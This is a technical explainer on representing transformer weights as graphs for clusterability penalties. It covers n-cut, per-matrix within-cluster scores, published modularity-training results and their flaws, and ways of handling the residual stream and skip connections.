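# How to represent a transformer's weights as a graph for clusterability penalties

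## What a weight graph is and what a transformer contains

A clusterability penalty is an extra term in a neural network's loss function, the quantity that training reduces. The term is smaller when the network's weights, the learned numbers that multiply signals passing between units, connect units strongly within groups and weakly between groups. The hope is that researchers could then study one group without understanding the rest, or remove a group and whatever the network does with it while leaving the rest working.

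A clusterability penalty is a function of a graph, so adding one to a training run requires defining the graph's nodes, its edges, and the weight of each edge. In a weight graph, the nodes are units of the network, and the edge weights are computed from the network's parameters without running it on data. There is little choice in how to define this graph for the simplest networks, but a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can be represented in several ways, and the resulting penalties reward different things.

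### The graph of a plain network

Most work on the subject starts from the graph that Filan and colleagues (2021) defined for the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Every neuron is a node, including the inputs and outputs. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge, whose weight is the absolute value of the network weight between them. No other pairs share an edge, and the graph omits biases.

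*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) defines the weight graph for convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters called kernels across an image. Each node is a channel, meaning one whole filtered copy of the image, and the weight of the edge between two channels is the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) of the kernel slice that links them. A 3×3 slice whose nine entries are each 0.1 or −0.1 gives an edge weight of 0.9. Where a batch-normalization layer rescales the channels in between, the edge weight includes the rescaling factor.

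Taking absolute values discards the difference between excitatory and inhibitory weights. A penalty should ignore that difference, because both kinds of weight carry influence from one group to another. Hod and colleagues also tried edges based on how strongly two neurons' activations correlate over a set of images. That graph requires data, and it can join two neurons that respond to the same input but have no connection.

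Three quantities turn the graph into a score. The degree of a node is the total weight of its edges. The volume of a cluster, vol(X), is the sum of its nodes' degrees. The normalized cut, or n-cut, of a partition into k clusters is then

n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ),

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster Xᵢ. Low means well separated. Each fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the n-cut can never exceed k. Dividing by volume blocks the cheap solution of cutting off one weakly attached neuron, because all the edges of a single node leave it and its fraction is exactly 1. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner that its authors replaced with *Clusterability in Neural Networks* and the paper by Hod and colleagues, points out that this n-cut differs from the standard definition by a factor of 2 and stays the same if all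 weights grow or shrink together.

A simpler score works on one weight matrix at a time. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, assign the rows and the columns of a matrix W to k clusters and compute

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over pairs i, j in the same cluster) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs).

C is the within-cluster share. A high value means the clusters are well separated, and a matrix without structure scores about 1/k when the k clusters have equal size. Training maximizes C alongside the ordinary objective, with a coefficient λ balancing the two. The same team later fine-tuned language models this way.

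Suppose a layer has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units, c and d. The edges a–c and b–d have weight 0.9, and the edges a–d and b–c have weight 0.1. The clusters are {a, c} and {b, d}. Each node has degree 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so each cluster has volume 2. The edges leaving each cluster have total weight 0.2, so each cluster adds 0.2/2 = 0.1 to the n-cut, for a total of 0.2. The squared weights inside the clusters sum to 1.62 and all squared weights sum to 1.64, so C is 1.62/1.64, or about 0.988.

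The two scores diverge when many small weights cross the cluster boundary. Suppose a hidden unit has one weight of 0.9 from its own cluster and a thousand weights of 0.01 from elsewhere. The within-cluster share of its total weight is 89% if the weights are squared, but only 8% if absolute values are used. Squaring also makes the penalty's gradient on a weight shrink as the weight does, so a penalty on C mainly reduces the large cross-cluster weights and barely changes the small ones.

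Both scores need a partition, and all but the smallest networks have too many to try them all. Spectral clustering is an approximate way to find a good partition. It builds the normalized Laplacian, a matrix made from the edge weights and degrees, and takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. It then uses these eigenvectors to place every node at a point in k-dimensional space and groups nearby points. The k smallest eigenvalues also add up to a lower bound on the n-cut of any partition into k clusters, so a penalty on eigenvalues needs no partition in advance. In the example above, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2, and the two smallest sum to exactly the n-cut of 0.2. Golechha and colleagues instead avoid the search by fixing arbitrary blocks of equal size before training and letting the weights adapt to them, having found that better starting clusters brought no lasting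 gain.

### Reading an n-cut

A low n-cut alone is weak evidence of learned structure. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, lowers the n-cut because a graph with fewer edges is easier to cut. To account for this, we can compare the trained network with a shuffled baseline, made by randomly permuting the entries within each weight matrix and clustering the resulting graph again. The shuffled network has the same sparsity and distribution of weights as the trained one, and differs only in how the weights are arranged.

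*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* applies this test to MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, pruned until 90% of the weights were zero and split into four clusters. A network passed if its n-cut was lower than those of all 320 of its shuffles. All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) passed, as did seven of ten on MNIST (handwritten digits). Only one of ten passed on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and five were less clusterable than all of their shuffles. The margin was small even on Fashion-MNIST, where the average n-cut was 1.88 for the networks and 1.99 for the shuffles. Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, widened that gap to 1.73 against 2.01.

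A control experiment in the same paper shows how much sparsity alone can lower n-cut. Networks trained on random pixels with random labels learned nothing, yet pruning lowered their n-cut from 2.34 to 2.09. Their shuffled versions averaged 2.08.

Filan and colleagues then trained for clusterability directly, using small MLPs that classified MNIST digits shrunk to 7×7 pixels, with ten runs per condition. Their regularizer lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93 without pruning and from 7.11 to 5.51 with pruning. An n-cut of 10.02 implies at least eleven clusters, so these values are not comparable with the figures near 2 above. They report little loss of accuracy. The penalty clearly lowers the n-cut, but pruning alone lowered it by 2.91, more than the penalty did in either setting. Some of that reduction comes from sparsity, which a shuffled copy of the pruned network also has. Only a reduction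 beyond what the shuffled copies show is evidence that the weights are arranged in clusters. The paper covers only image classifiers, so its graph and results do not address attention or a vocabulary.

### The parts of a transformer

A decoder-only transformer, the kind that generates text, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for each possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out its matrices in a common notation. An embedding matrix holds one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. At each position in the text, the token's row is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that every later component takes input from and adds its output to. A residual coordinate is one entry of this vector in the basis that the stored weights use.

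The table gives the matrix shapes, with the sizes for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. A matrix "reads" if it takes its input from the residual stream and "writes" if its output goes into the stream.

| Matrix | Shape | GPT-2 small | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, W_E | vocabulary × d | 50,257 × 768 | writes |
| Query, key and value, W_Q, W_K, W_V (per head) | d × d_h | 768 × 64 | reads |
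| Attention output, W_O (per head) | d_h × d | 64 × 768 | writes |
| MLP input, W_in | d × d_ffn | 768 × 3,072 | reads |
| MLP output, W_out | d_ffn × d | 3,072 × 768 | writes |
| Unembedding, W_U | d × vocabulary | 768 × 50,257 | reads |

Each layer has an attention block and then an MLP block. An attention head moves information between positions. For position i looking back at position j, it computes the score

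xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ / √d_h,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. A softmax function turns the scores into shares aᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the head adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O to the stream at position i. The matrices thus act in pairs. The product W_Q W_Kᵀ, the QK matrix, determines where the head looks, and the product W_V W_O, the OV matrix, determines what it moves. Both are d × d. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, show, the heads of a layer are independent and additive. Most code joins their outputs and multiplies them by one large matrix, but the result equals the sum of what each head would add alone.

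The MLP block computes g(x W_in) W_out, where g is a nonlinear function that acts on each of the d_ffn neurons separately. On its own, the block is the kind of network that Filan and colleagues represented as a graph.

Modern models normalize the vector before each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the d coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and other models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Finally, the unembedding matrix turns the last vector into one number per vocabulary token, and another softmax converts these numbers into probabilities.

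Four features of this design break the MLP recipe:

- All layers share the residual stream, so there is no chain of adjacent layers to follow: any two layers, however far apart, have what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights between them, the product of the earlier layer's output matrix and the later layer's input matrix.
- Attention multiplies signals by other signals, whereas an edge in the MLP graph stands for a fixed number that multiplies one signal.
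- Normalization divides each residual coordinate by a quantity that depends on all of them, and no weight matrix contains an entry for that dependence.
- The embedding and unembedding matrices link every residual coordinate to every token in the vocabulary, so any cluster of coordinates has edges to all of them.

Image networks with skip connections have a smaller version of the shared stream, in which one unit feeds several layers. In a footnote, Hod and colleagues count each such input as a separate neuron. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks and an unembedding, so the same rule would turn one residual coordinate into up to 25 input nodes.

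Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give a full list of nodes for a transformer. A node is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, a read from one residual coordinate or a write to one, and an edge is any nonzero entry of a weight matrix. They designed these definitions for models trained to have very few nonzero weights, about one in a thousand in the sparsest. In one of those models, the circuit that decides whether a string of Python code should close with a single or a double quotation mark needs only 12 nodes and 9 edges. An ordinary model has almost no weights that are exactly zero, so nearly every possible edge would be present, and all the information would be in the sizes of the weights. A clusterability penalty can therefore use the same nodes, but it needs weighted edges instead of edges that are only present or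 absent.

### Three demands on any graph

**The score should not change when a rewrite of the parameters leaves the network's output identical for every input.** Otherwise, training can lower the penalty without changing what the network computes. This can happen in the small layer above if its hidden units use the ReLU function, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights into c by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the output unchanged but raises the layer's n-cut from 0.2 to about 0.44, while C happens to stay at 0.988. Filan and colleagues normalize the weights to remove this freedom to rescale. A transformer also has a larger freedom. Elhage and colleagues note that one can rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

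If a weight graph has no edges between clusters, no influence should pass between them. This holds exactly in a plain MLP, provided the clusters run through all the layers. If every cross-cluster weight is zero, each output depends only on the inputs in its own cluster, and deleting one cluster does not change what the others compute. In a transformer, normalization could still carry influence between clusters even if all the cross-cluster weights were zero.

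Weights that are small but not zero give a much weaker assurance, even in a plain network, because leaks add up with depth. Stacking twelve copies of the 0.9/0.1 layer, without the nonlinear function to keep the arithmetic simple, gives a combined matrix with about 0.53 on the diagonal and 0.47 off it. Each layer has a C of 0.988, but the whole stack has a C of 0.57, not far above the 0.5 of a matrix with no structure.

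**The score must be differentiable and quick to compute.** Gradient descent can only improve a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, so Golechha and colleagues reject earlier modularity measures that use conditional entropy, sampling or discrete computation. Their own measure, C, takes one pass over the entries of a matrix, so the time to compute it grows with n² for an n × n matrix. Richer graphs need far more computation. A graph with an edge for every virtual weight between MLP neurons in different layers of GPT-2 small would have about 620 million edges, five times the number of parameters in the model, and training would have to recompute them whenever it evaluated the penalty. Unlike the raw matrices, though, virtual weights stay the same when the residual stream is rotated, because the rotation cancels out in the product.

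## Scoring each weight matrix separately

The simplest way to put a clusterability penalty on a transformer is to ignore how its matrices connect. Every weight matrix becomes a small graph of its own, with input units on one side, output units on the other, and one edge for each entry. Computing the within-cluster share C takes only the entries of that matrix and a cluster label for each row and column. The training loss then combines the scores of all the chosen matrices:

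loss = cross-entropy − λ Σ C(W),

where cross-entropy is the ordinary measure of prediction error.

GPT-2 small has 24 MLP matrices, so penalizing them all creates 24 graphs, each with residual coordinates on one side and neurons on the other. Every neuron appears in two of these graphs, as an output of W_in and as an input of W_out. These are separate nodes and can have different labels.

Differentiating C shows that the penalty shrinks a cross-cluster weight w in proportion to 2wC/S and enlarges a within-cluster weight w in proportion to 2w(1 − C)/S, where S is the sum of all squared weights in the matrix. Once C is near 1, the second effect nearly disappears, and the penalty acts like weight decay (a standard training term that pulls weights towards zero) on the cross-cluster entries alone. Because S grows with the size of the matrix, a given λ has 1/576 of the effect on each entry of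 GPT-2 small's W_in that it has on each entry of a 64 × 64 matrix, if the weights are equally large on average.

### From spectral clusters to fixed blocks

In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) first tried the method on small image classifiers. They trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the data), searched for clusters in one layer, and then trained for ten more epochs with the penalty added.

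The search adapts the spectral clustering that Filan and colleagues applied to whole networks in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). It starts from a matrix of similarities between input and output units, which can be the weight matrix itself. It divides each entry by the square root of the product of its row and column sums, then computes the k leading singular vectors of the result. K-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points, then forms the clusters from these vectors.

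As printed, the algorithm runs k-means once for the inputs and once for the outputs. The two runs number their clusters independently, so input cluster 1 may correspond to output cluster 3. An implementation has to pair the clusters before computing C, because a perfectly separated matrix scores 0 if the pairing is wrong.

The 2024 paper also tested a second similarity measure, based on how alike the weights' gradients were during training. The reasoning was that weights that change together probably belong to the same mechanism. Neither measure showed much structure in networks trained without the penalty. With two clusters, the score on CIFAR-10 was about 0.6, where chance is 0.5.

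The formula in that paper sums the weights without squaring them, so positive and negative weights can cancel. For example, a matrix with 0.9 in both within-cluster positions and 0.5 and −0.5 in the two cross-cluster positions gets a perfect score of 1, because the cross-cluster weights sum to zero. With squared weights, C is 1.62/2.12, or 0.76.

In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) switched to squares for this reason and extended the method to transformers. They also simplified the procedure by mostly skipping the initial training without the penalty, because its length made no difference. Gradient-based clusters gave a slightly better start, but the advantage did not last, so they used fixed, contiguous blocks of equal size, normally four. The paper is the second version of a work that was retitled *Studying Cross-cluster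 Modularity in Neural Networks* in July 2025.

Arbitrary blocks are harmless in an untrained network because its hidden neurons are interchangeable, so any division into four equal groups can be made contiguous by renumbering the neurons. In a pretrained language model, the neurons already have functions, and an arbitrary block boundary may separate neurons that work together. Fine-tuning then has to move or rebuild the functions that the boundary splits. The comparison of starting clusters doesn't show how much of a problem this is in a large pretrained model.

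The paper gives λ as 40 in the main text and 20 in its hyperparameter table, and reports that results are stable across values. Both values are large relative to the task loss. At λ = 40, raising one matrix from C = 0.25 to C = 1 lowers the loss by 30, while guessing at random gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.3 for ten image classes and 10.8 for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The penalty can therefore outweigh the task loss until C is close to its maximum, which may be why the choice of λ matters little. The paper also writes the penalty with a minus sign in one formula and a plus sign in another. If C is the within-cluster share, only the minus sign rewards separation.

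The penalized matrices varied by model. In the CIFAR-10 network, the clustered layer shown in the paper is a 64 × 64 matrix between two fully connected layers. It holds 4,096 of the network's roughly 267,000 weights, or 1.5%. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the penalty covered every component. In the language models, it covered the MLP input and output matrices but not attention or the embeddings.

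### How far the scores rise

Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a small open language model, on Wikipedia text. The first four columns below give their results, and the last two convert the final scores into weights.

| Clusters | C by chance | C before | C after two epochs | Typical cross-cluster weight, relative to a within-cluster one | Share of total absolute weight between clusters |
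|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 | 13% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 | 11% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 | 10% | 28% |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 | 10% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 | 9% | 39% |

The conversion is short. With k equal clusters, there are k − 1 cross-cluster entries for every within-cluster entry. If r is the ratio of a typical (root-mean-square) cross-cluster weight to a typical within-cluster weight, then C = 1/(1 + (k − 1)r²), and therefore

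r = √((1 − C) / ((k − 1)C)).

For four clusters, this is √(0.0342 / (3 × 0.9658)), or about 0.11. Even at a score of 0.966, then, a typical cross-cluster weight is about a ninth as large as a within-cluster one, and there are three times as many cross-cluster weights. If the two kinds of weight have distributions of similar shape, about a quarter of the total absolute weight is still between clusters. The n-cut would then be about 1, compared with 3 for a matrix without structure.

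The last two columns also show why scores for different numbers of clusters are hard to compare. The eight-cluster model has the smallest individual cross-cluster weights relative to its other weights. It still has the lowest C in the table, because it has so many cross-cluster weights that together they make up the largest share of the total.

Fine-tuning can rearrange a pretrained model's weights in two epochs. How much this worsens its predictions is less clear, because the table doesn't list language-modelling loss next to the scores.

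To study this trade-off in GPT-2 small, the team trained each MLP matrix with the penalty until the matrix's score stopped improving or the model's performance began to fall. They called the resulting score the matrix's maximum clusterability. Input matrices reached higher values than output matrices in every layer except the first. Because the team tested the matrices one at a time, the results don't show whether all 24 could reach their maxima together. In a separate run, the team penalized the input matrices of all the layers jointly. They kept the model from the end of the first epoch to avoid overfitting, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the same text without the penalty.

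The arithmetic transformer gave the cleanest result. It was trained to add two numbers modulo 113 and had one layer, four attention heads, a residual stream of 128 coordinates and an MLP of 128 neurons. It solved the task completely, and every component reached full clusterability. The frequency patterns in its embeddings closely resembled those that Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 in a transformer trained on the same task without a penalty, so it seems to have learned the same algorithm.

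This was an easy case. The model had no layer normalization, so clusters could not influence one another through a shared scale, and no second layer in which signals could mix again. Modular addition may also be unusually easy to separate, since several parts of a network can each compute a partial answer from the same two inputs, and the unembedding can add these answers together. Language models have normalization and many layers, so the result is weak evidence that they could separate as fully.

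### Switching clusters off

Clusters are useful for removing a capability only if they do different things. Golechha and colleagues tested this with two kinds of ablation. They zeroed the activations of all clusters but one to see whether the remaining cluster was sufficient for a prediction, and they zeroed only one cluster to see whether it was necessary.

On CIFAR-10, some clusters looked highly specialized. One was necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and another for recognizing trucks. A third handled ships and helped with airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front. The paper reports above 95% accuracy for the intact model on every class. A network with a single convolutional layer does not normally reach that accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 images, so it was probably measured on training images.

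A repeat of the single-cluster test on GPT-2 small used only samples that the intact model predicts correctly. The paper defines the resulting counts inconsistently. In the main text, they are the number of clusters a sample needs, and most samples in the clustered model need one or two, which suggests specialization. In an appendix, they are the number of clusters that fail when left on their own, so a count of one means that any of the other three is sufficient alone, which suggests redundancy. Because of this inconsistency, the GPT-2 result supports neither conclusion.

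The third version, from July 2025, extends the ablations to Pythia and to Gemma, a family of open models from Google. The second version's abstract reported "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" (a circuit is the part of a network that performs a given task). The third version still reports smaller circuits but withdraws the claim of specialization, because it finds that clustered models are no more specialized by task than unclustered ones. The title changed accordingly, from a claim that modular training aids interpretability to a neutral description of the study.

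An independent retest explains how the early ablations could mislead. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) trained larger image classifiers with and without the same penalty. They split the hidden layers of both into four blocks, then measured the mutual information between each image's class and the block that responded most strongly to the image. With four blocks, this measure ranges from 0, when the block reveals nothing about the class, to at most 1.39. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, the penalized network scored 0.049 and the unpenalized one 0.036. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 0.139 and 0.114. Both differences are about the size of the variation between training runs.

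They then assigned each class to the block that most often had the strongest response to it, switched the blocks off one at a time, and recorded how much accuracy fell.

| Network and layer | Drop on the block's own classes | Drop on all other classes | Most classes in one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized, second hidden layer | 37.4 points | 15.5 points | 69 of 100 |
| Unpenalized, second hidden layer | 32.2 points | 21.6 points | 39 of 100 |
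| Penalized, third hidden layer | 24.5 points | 10.6 points | 86 of 100 |
| Unpenalized, third hidden layer | 19.9 points | 13.1 points | 45 of 100 |

Even in the unpenalized network, switching off an arbitrary block lowers accuracy on some classes much more than on others. A chart of class accuracies for a clustered network is therefore evidence of specialization only when compared with the same chart for an unclustered one. The penalty does seem to increase specialization, since the gap between a block's own classes and the rest is about twice as large with it. But these figures come from a single training run, and the penalized network assigned 86 of the 100 classes to one block, so removing that block is not a targeted removal.

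The groupings were also unstable. When Rossigneux and Haroun compared independently trained networks with four and eight clusters, 21.7% of the class pairs that shared a cluster in the four-cluster network also shared one in the eight-cluster network. Random assignment would give 23.7%.

The penalty did little harm to accuracy in this retest. The penalized network lost 1.1 percentage points on ImageNet-100 (57.7% against 58.8%) and gained 1.2 on CIFAR-100, where results varied more between runs. The paper's introduction, which describes the penalty as damaging to accuracy, suggests a larger effect than this. On this evidence, the main weakness of the per-matrix penalty is that the clusters it produces have no particular task.

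Other training methods do produce groups that handle particular tasks. Rossigneux and Haroun's own method leaves the weights free and sends each image through only one block, while a training term keeps all the blocks in use. Its mutual information on ImageNet-100 was 0.649 at nearly the same accuracy. For language models, *CORTEX* (2026) describes a way to assign groups of parameters to areas of knowledge, using the gradients that texts from each area produce. Both methods use information about the inputs, which C does not use.

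Such information may not be needed during training, however. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) penalized only the amount of connection in MLPs and a small transformer that learned several tasks at once. They set no cluster boundaries beforehand. When they tested the trained networks, they found compact subnetworks that preserved one task and did worse on the others, so a penalty on weights is compatible with specialization.

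### Smaller circuits

The finding that appears in every version of the paper is about circuit size. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed connections one after another as long as the network could still recognize the class, then counted the weights left in the circuit. The unclustered network's circuits had on average 61.25% more weights than the clustered network's. The difference ranged from 33% for airplanes to 90% for dogs. On MNIST, it averaged about 38% and ranged from 8% to 68%.

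A smaller circuit is easier to examine, but its size may depend more on how many strong weights the network has than on how they are arranged. The penalty pushes three-quarters of the clustered matrix towards zero, which makes those weights easy to prune. In the CIFAR-10 network, the cross-cluster part of the 64 × 64 matrix makes up about 1.1% of all weights, while the circuits occupy at most about 1% of the network. Removing those weights could therefore be enough to explain the difference in circuit size. Comparing the clustered network with one that has the same number of small weights in random positions would separate the two explanations, as shuffling does for the n-cut, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

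Golechha and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that separated layers should be easier to interpret. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that a layer of n neurons can hold grows exponentially with n, and language models are thought to use such directions to represent concepts. If every direction has to stay within one of four blocks, the exponent shrinks to a quarter, and researchers have far fewer candidates to search. They acknowledge that this also reduces the layer's expressive power. The argument assumes that directions stay within blocks, but removing cross-cluster weights from a matrix does not ensure this, because two blocks can each hold half of the same concept.

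### Perfect scores on matrices that mix everything

The per-matrix graph has a more basic defect, which would remain even if every score were perfect. Consider an MLP block with two residual coordinates and two neurons, and leave out the nonlinear function. W_in is the identity matrix, so coordinate 1 feeds neuron 1 and coordinate 2 feeds neuron 2. W_out is a swap matrix, so neuron 1 writes to coordinate 2 and neuron 2 writes to coordinate 1:

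W_in = [1 0; 0 1], W_out = [0 1; 1 0].

W_in scores C = 1 if coordinate 1 and neuron 1 form its first cluster, and W_out scores C = 1 if neuron 1 and coordinate 2 form its first cluster. Yet the two matrices together move everything from coordinate 1 to coordinate 2. Both scores are perfect only because coordinate 2 has one label where the block reads it and another where the block writes to it. With one shared labelling, W_in still scores 1, but W_out scores 0 because all its weight crosses the cluster boundary. The mean is then 0.5, the score expected by chance with two clusters.

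In a plain chain of layers, we could fix this case by renaming the outputs, but we can't in a transformer, because W_out writes to the same coordinates that W_in and every later block read.

A slightly larger example can't be repaired even in a plain chain. Suppose a layer has four inputs and four hidden units, and all the nonzero weights are 1. The first matrix connects inputs 1 and 2 to hidden units 1 and 2, and inputs 3 and 4 to hidden units 3 and 4. The second matrix connects hidden units 1 and 3 to outputs 1 and 2, and hidden units 2 and 4 to outputs 3 and 4. Each matrix scores C = 1 under its own labels. But every output adds a hidden unit fed by inputs 1 and 2 to one fed by inputs 3 and 4, so it is the sum of all four inputs. If the hidden units keep the labels they had in the first matrix, the second matrix scores 0.5 however we label the outputs.

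Engineers use this effect to save computation. *Monarch* (2022) introduced matrices made by multiplying block-diagonal factors, whose nonzero entries all lie in square blocks along the diagonal, with a fixed reordering of the units between factors. *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025) explains that two such factors can approximate dense matrices with little loss and are expressive enough for the attention and MLP layers of language models. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with 32 × 32 blocks, the two factors hold 65,536 weights, a sixteenth of the original number. Each factor would get a perfect C under its own labels, but their product could connect every input to every output. A network trained on separate scores can therefore satisfy the penalty completely without forming separate modules.

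Some evidence suggests that the labels would disagree in practice. Lange et al., in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, grouped the same hidden units by their relation to the network's inputs and again by their relation to its outputs. Methods of the same kind mostly agreed with one another, but the input-based and output-based groupings had little in common. Because these groupings are not clusters of weights, they are only indirect evidence that the best division of a layer for the incoming matrix may be a poor one for the outgoing matrix.

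The July 2025 version fixes this by matching the labels, so that a unit belongs to the same cluster as an output of one matrix and as an input to the next. Contiguous equal blocks do this automatically if every matrix has the same number of blocks in the same order. Neurons 1 to 768 of a GPT-2 MLP are then the first cluster in both W_in and W_out, and residual coordinates 1 to 192 are the first cluster everywhere. Problems can arise from running spectral clustering on each matrix separately, or from reporting separate scores without stating how the labels line up. Related clusters can also be found after training. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes a method that links components in different layers if they tend to be important for the same inputs. These links can reveal a pathway through several layers, but they do not stop signals from leaving it.

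Small cross-cluster weights can also accumulate across matrices even when the cluster labels match. Suppose W_in and W_out both score 0.966 with four matched clusters, and their weights are otherwise random and independent. Ignoring the nonlinearity between them, their product scores about 0.933, and a typical cross-cluster entry grows from 11% to 15% of the size of a typical within-cluster entry.

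### Paths outside the MLP

Suppose the labels match and every MLP matrix scores exactly 1, so that neurons in cluster 1 read from and write to only the coordinates of cluster 1. If attention has no penalty, signals can still cross between clusters in every layer. A head's OV matrix can read a cluster 1 coordinate at one token position and write the result to a cluster 2 coordinate at another, where the neurons of cluster 2 can read it. Its QK matrix can also make the head's attention pattern depend on the coordinates of cluster 1, which then control what information reaches cluster 2. Normalization and the embeddings add further connections that the MLP scores don't measure.

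Even weak mixing through attention accumulates across layers, as the small leaks did in the previous section's twelve-layer stack. Suppose two coordinates are in different clusters, and each layer's attention block adds a tenth of each coordinate to itself and a tenth to the other. If nothing else acts on them, C falls from 0.992 after one layer to 0.61 after twelve, although every MLP matrix still has a perfect score.

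The joint GPT-2 run penalized only the input matrices, which left one more way for information to mix between blocks. Each neuron learns to read from one block of coordinates but can write to all of them, so the next layer's MLP receives a mixture even if no attention head has moved information between blocks.

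## Adding the residual stream and the embeddings as shared nodes

Scoring each matrix separately misses the mixing between matrices because it ignores that one layer's W_out writes to the same residual coordinates that the next layer's W_in reads from. To capture this, a weight graph has to join the matrices at the residual stream, and there are two ways to do it.

### One node per coordinate, or one per block

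The simpler graph has a single node for each residual coordinate. GPT-2 small has 768 of these nodes, and every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, in all 12 layers, connects to them. Each coordinate therefore has one cluster label for the whole model. *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (2020) sets a precedent by describing a network as one fixed graph and treating each layer as a round of messages along its edges.

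A shared node discards the order of the layers. If a layer 12 neuron writes to a coordinate and a layer 1 neuron reads from it, the graph contains a path between them, even though layer 1 runs before layer 12. The graph overstates how connected the model is. This may matter less in very deep networks. *Branch Specialization*, an article on image models, points out that the blocks of a residual network can be viewed as parallel branches, and suggests that a layer's exact depth may not matter much in networks like the 152-layer ResNet.

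The second graph keeps the blocks in order. Each block has two nodes for every residual stream coordinate, one for the value before the block and one for the value after it. An identity edge joins the two, because the block adds its output to the old value. Another identity edge joins the "after" node to the next block's "before" node. These edges have no trained parameters, so their weight, ρ, is a hyperparameter.

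The effect of ρ is visible in the previous section's two-neuron block, where W_in is the identity matrix and W_out swaps the two coordinates. There are two sensible ways to split this graph in half. The first follows the weights, grouping coordinate 1 before the block with neuron 1 and with coordinate 2 after the block. It cuts only the two identity edges. The second keeps the two copies of each coordinate together and cuts the two weights in W_out. Every cluster has a volume of 4 + 2ρ, so the scores are

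n-cut following the weights = 2ρ / (2 + ρ),
n-cut keeping coordinates together = 2 / (2 + ρ).

At ρ = 0, the first split gets a perfect 0, the same misleading result as separate matrices. The second split scores better once ρ exceeds 1. A very large ρ therefore forces the same labels as a shared node, but it also makes the score misleadingly low. At ρ = 1,000, the second split has an n-cut of only 0.002, although half of the block's weight crosses between clusters, because the identity edges inflate the volumes. With true shared nodes, the same split has an n-cut of 1, the value for two clusters without structure. Leaving the identity edges out of the degrees fixes this. The first split then scores ρ and the second scores 1, so any ρ above 1 gives the shared-node result.

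### What others have done with skip connections

The most explicit graphs come from research on metanetworks, which are neural networks that take another network's weights as input. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) draws each residual connection as an extra edge with a fixed weight of 1. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (Kofinas and colleagues, 2024) writes the connection as f(x) + Ix, where I is the identity matrix, which gives the same weight. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) still builds on both constructions.

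An identity edge with a weight of 1 represents the computation faithfully, and a metanetwork can learn what such an edge means. But an n-cut adds this weight to the other weights, and their total is much larger. Suppose the average weight in GPT-2 small has size 0.1. The node for a coordinate just before an MLP block has 3,072 edges into W_in, with a total weight of about 307, while its two identity edges add only 2. The partition into four clusters with the lowest n-cut then splits the graph by depth, with three layers in each cluster. If we leave out the embeddings, its n-cut is about 0.001 whatever the model has learned, so a penalty on this graph would have almost nothing to improve. Shared nodes rule out this partition because a coordinate must keep the same label in every layer.

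*Clusterability in Neural Networks* reports that three ResNets trained on ImageNet had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies (for ResNet-50, 4.13 against 4.19), but it defines edges only between adjacent layers and doesn't explain how skip connections enter the graph. The documentation of *nn-clustering-pytorch*, a code library for clustering networks from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, doesn't include skip connections in its list of supported layer types. The ResNet scores are therefore poor evidence about clusters in a residual stream. Hod and colleagues count a unit that feeds several layers as several separate neurons, which amounts to setting ρ = 0.

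Per-block copies let a coordinate belong to one cluster in early layers and another in later layers, which shared nodes don't allow. But the stream carries the old value forward, so the second cluster also receives what the first one wrote there, unless some component erases it. Shared nodes are the safer choice for a penalty meant to remove clusters. The previous section's matched contiguous blocks have the same effect as shared nodes.

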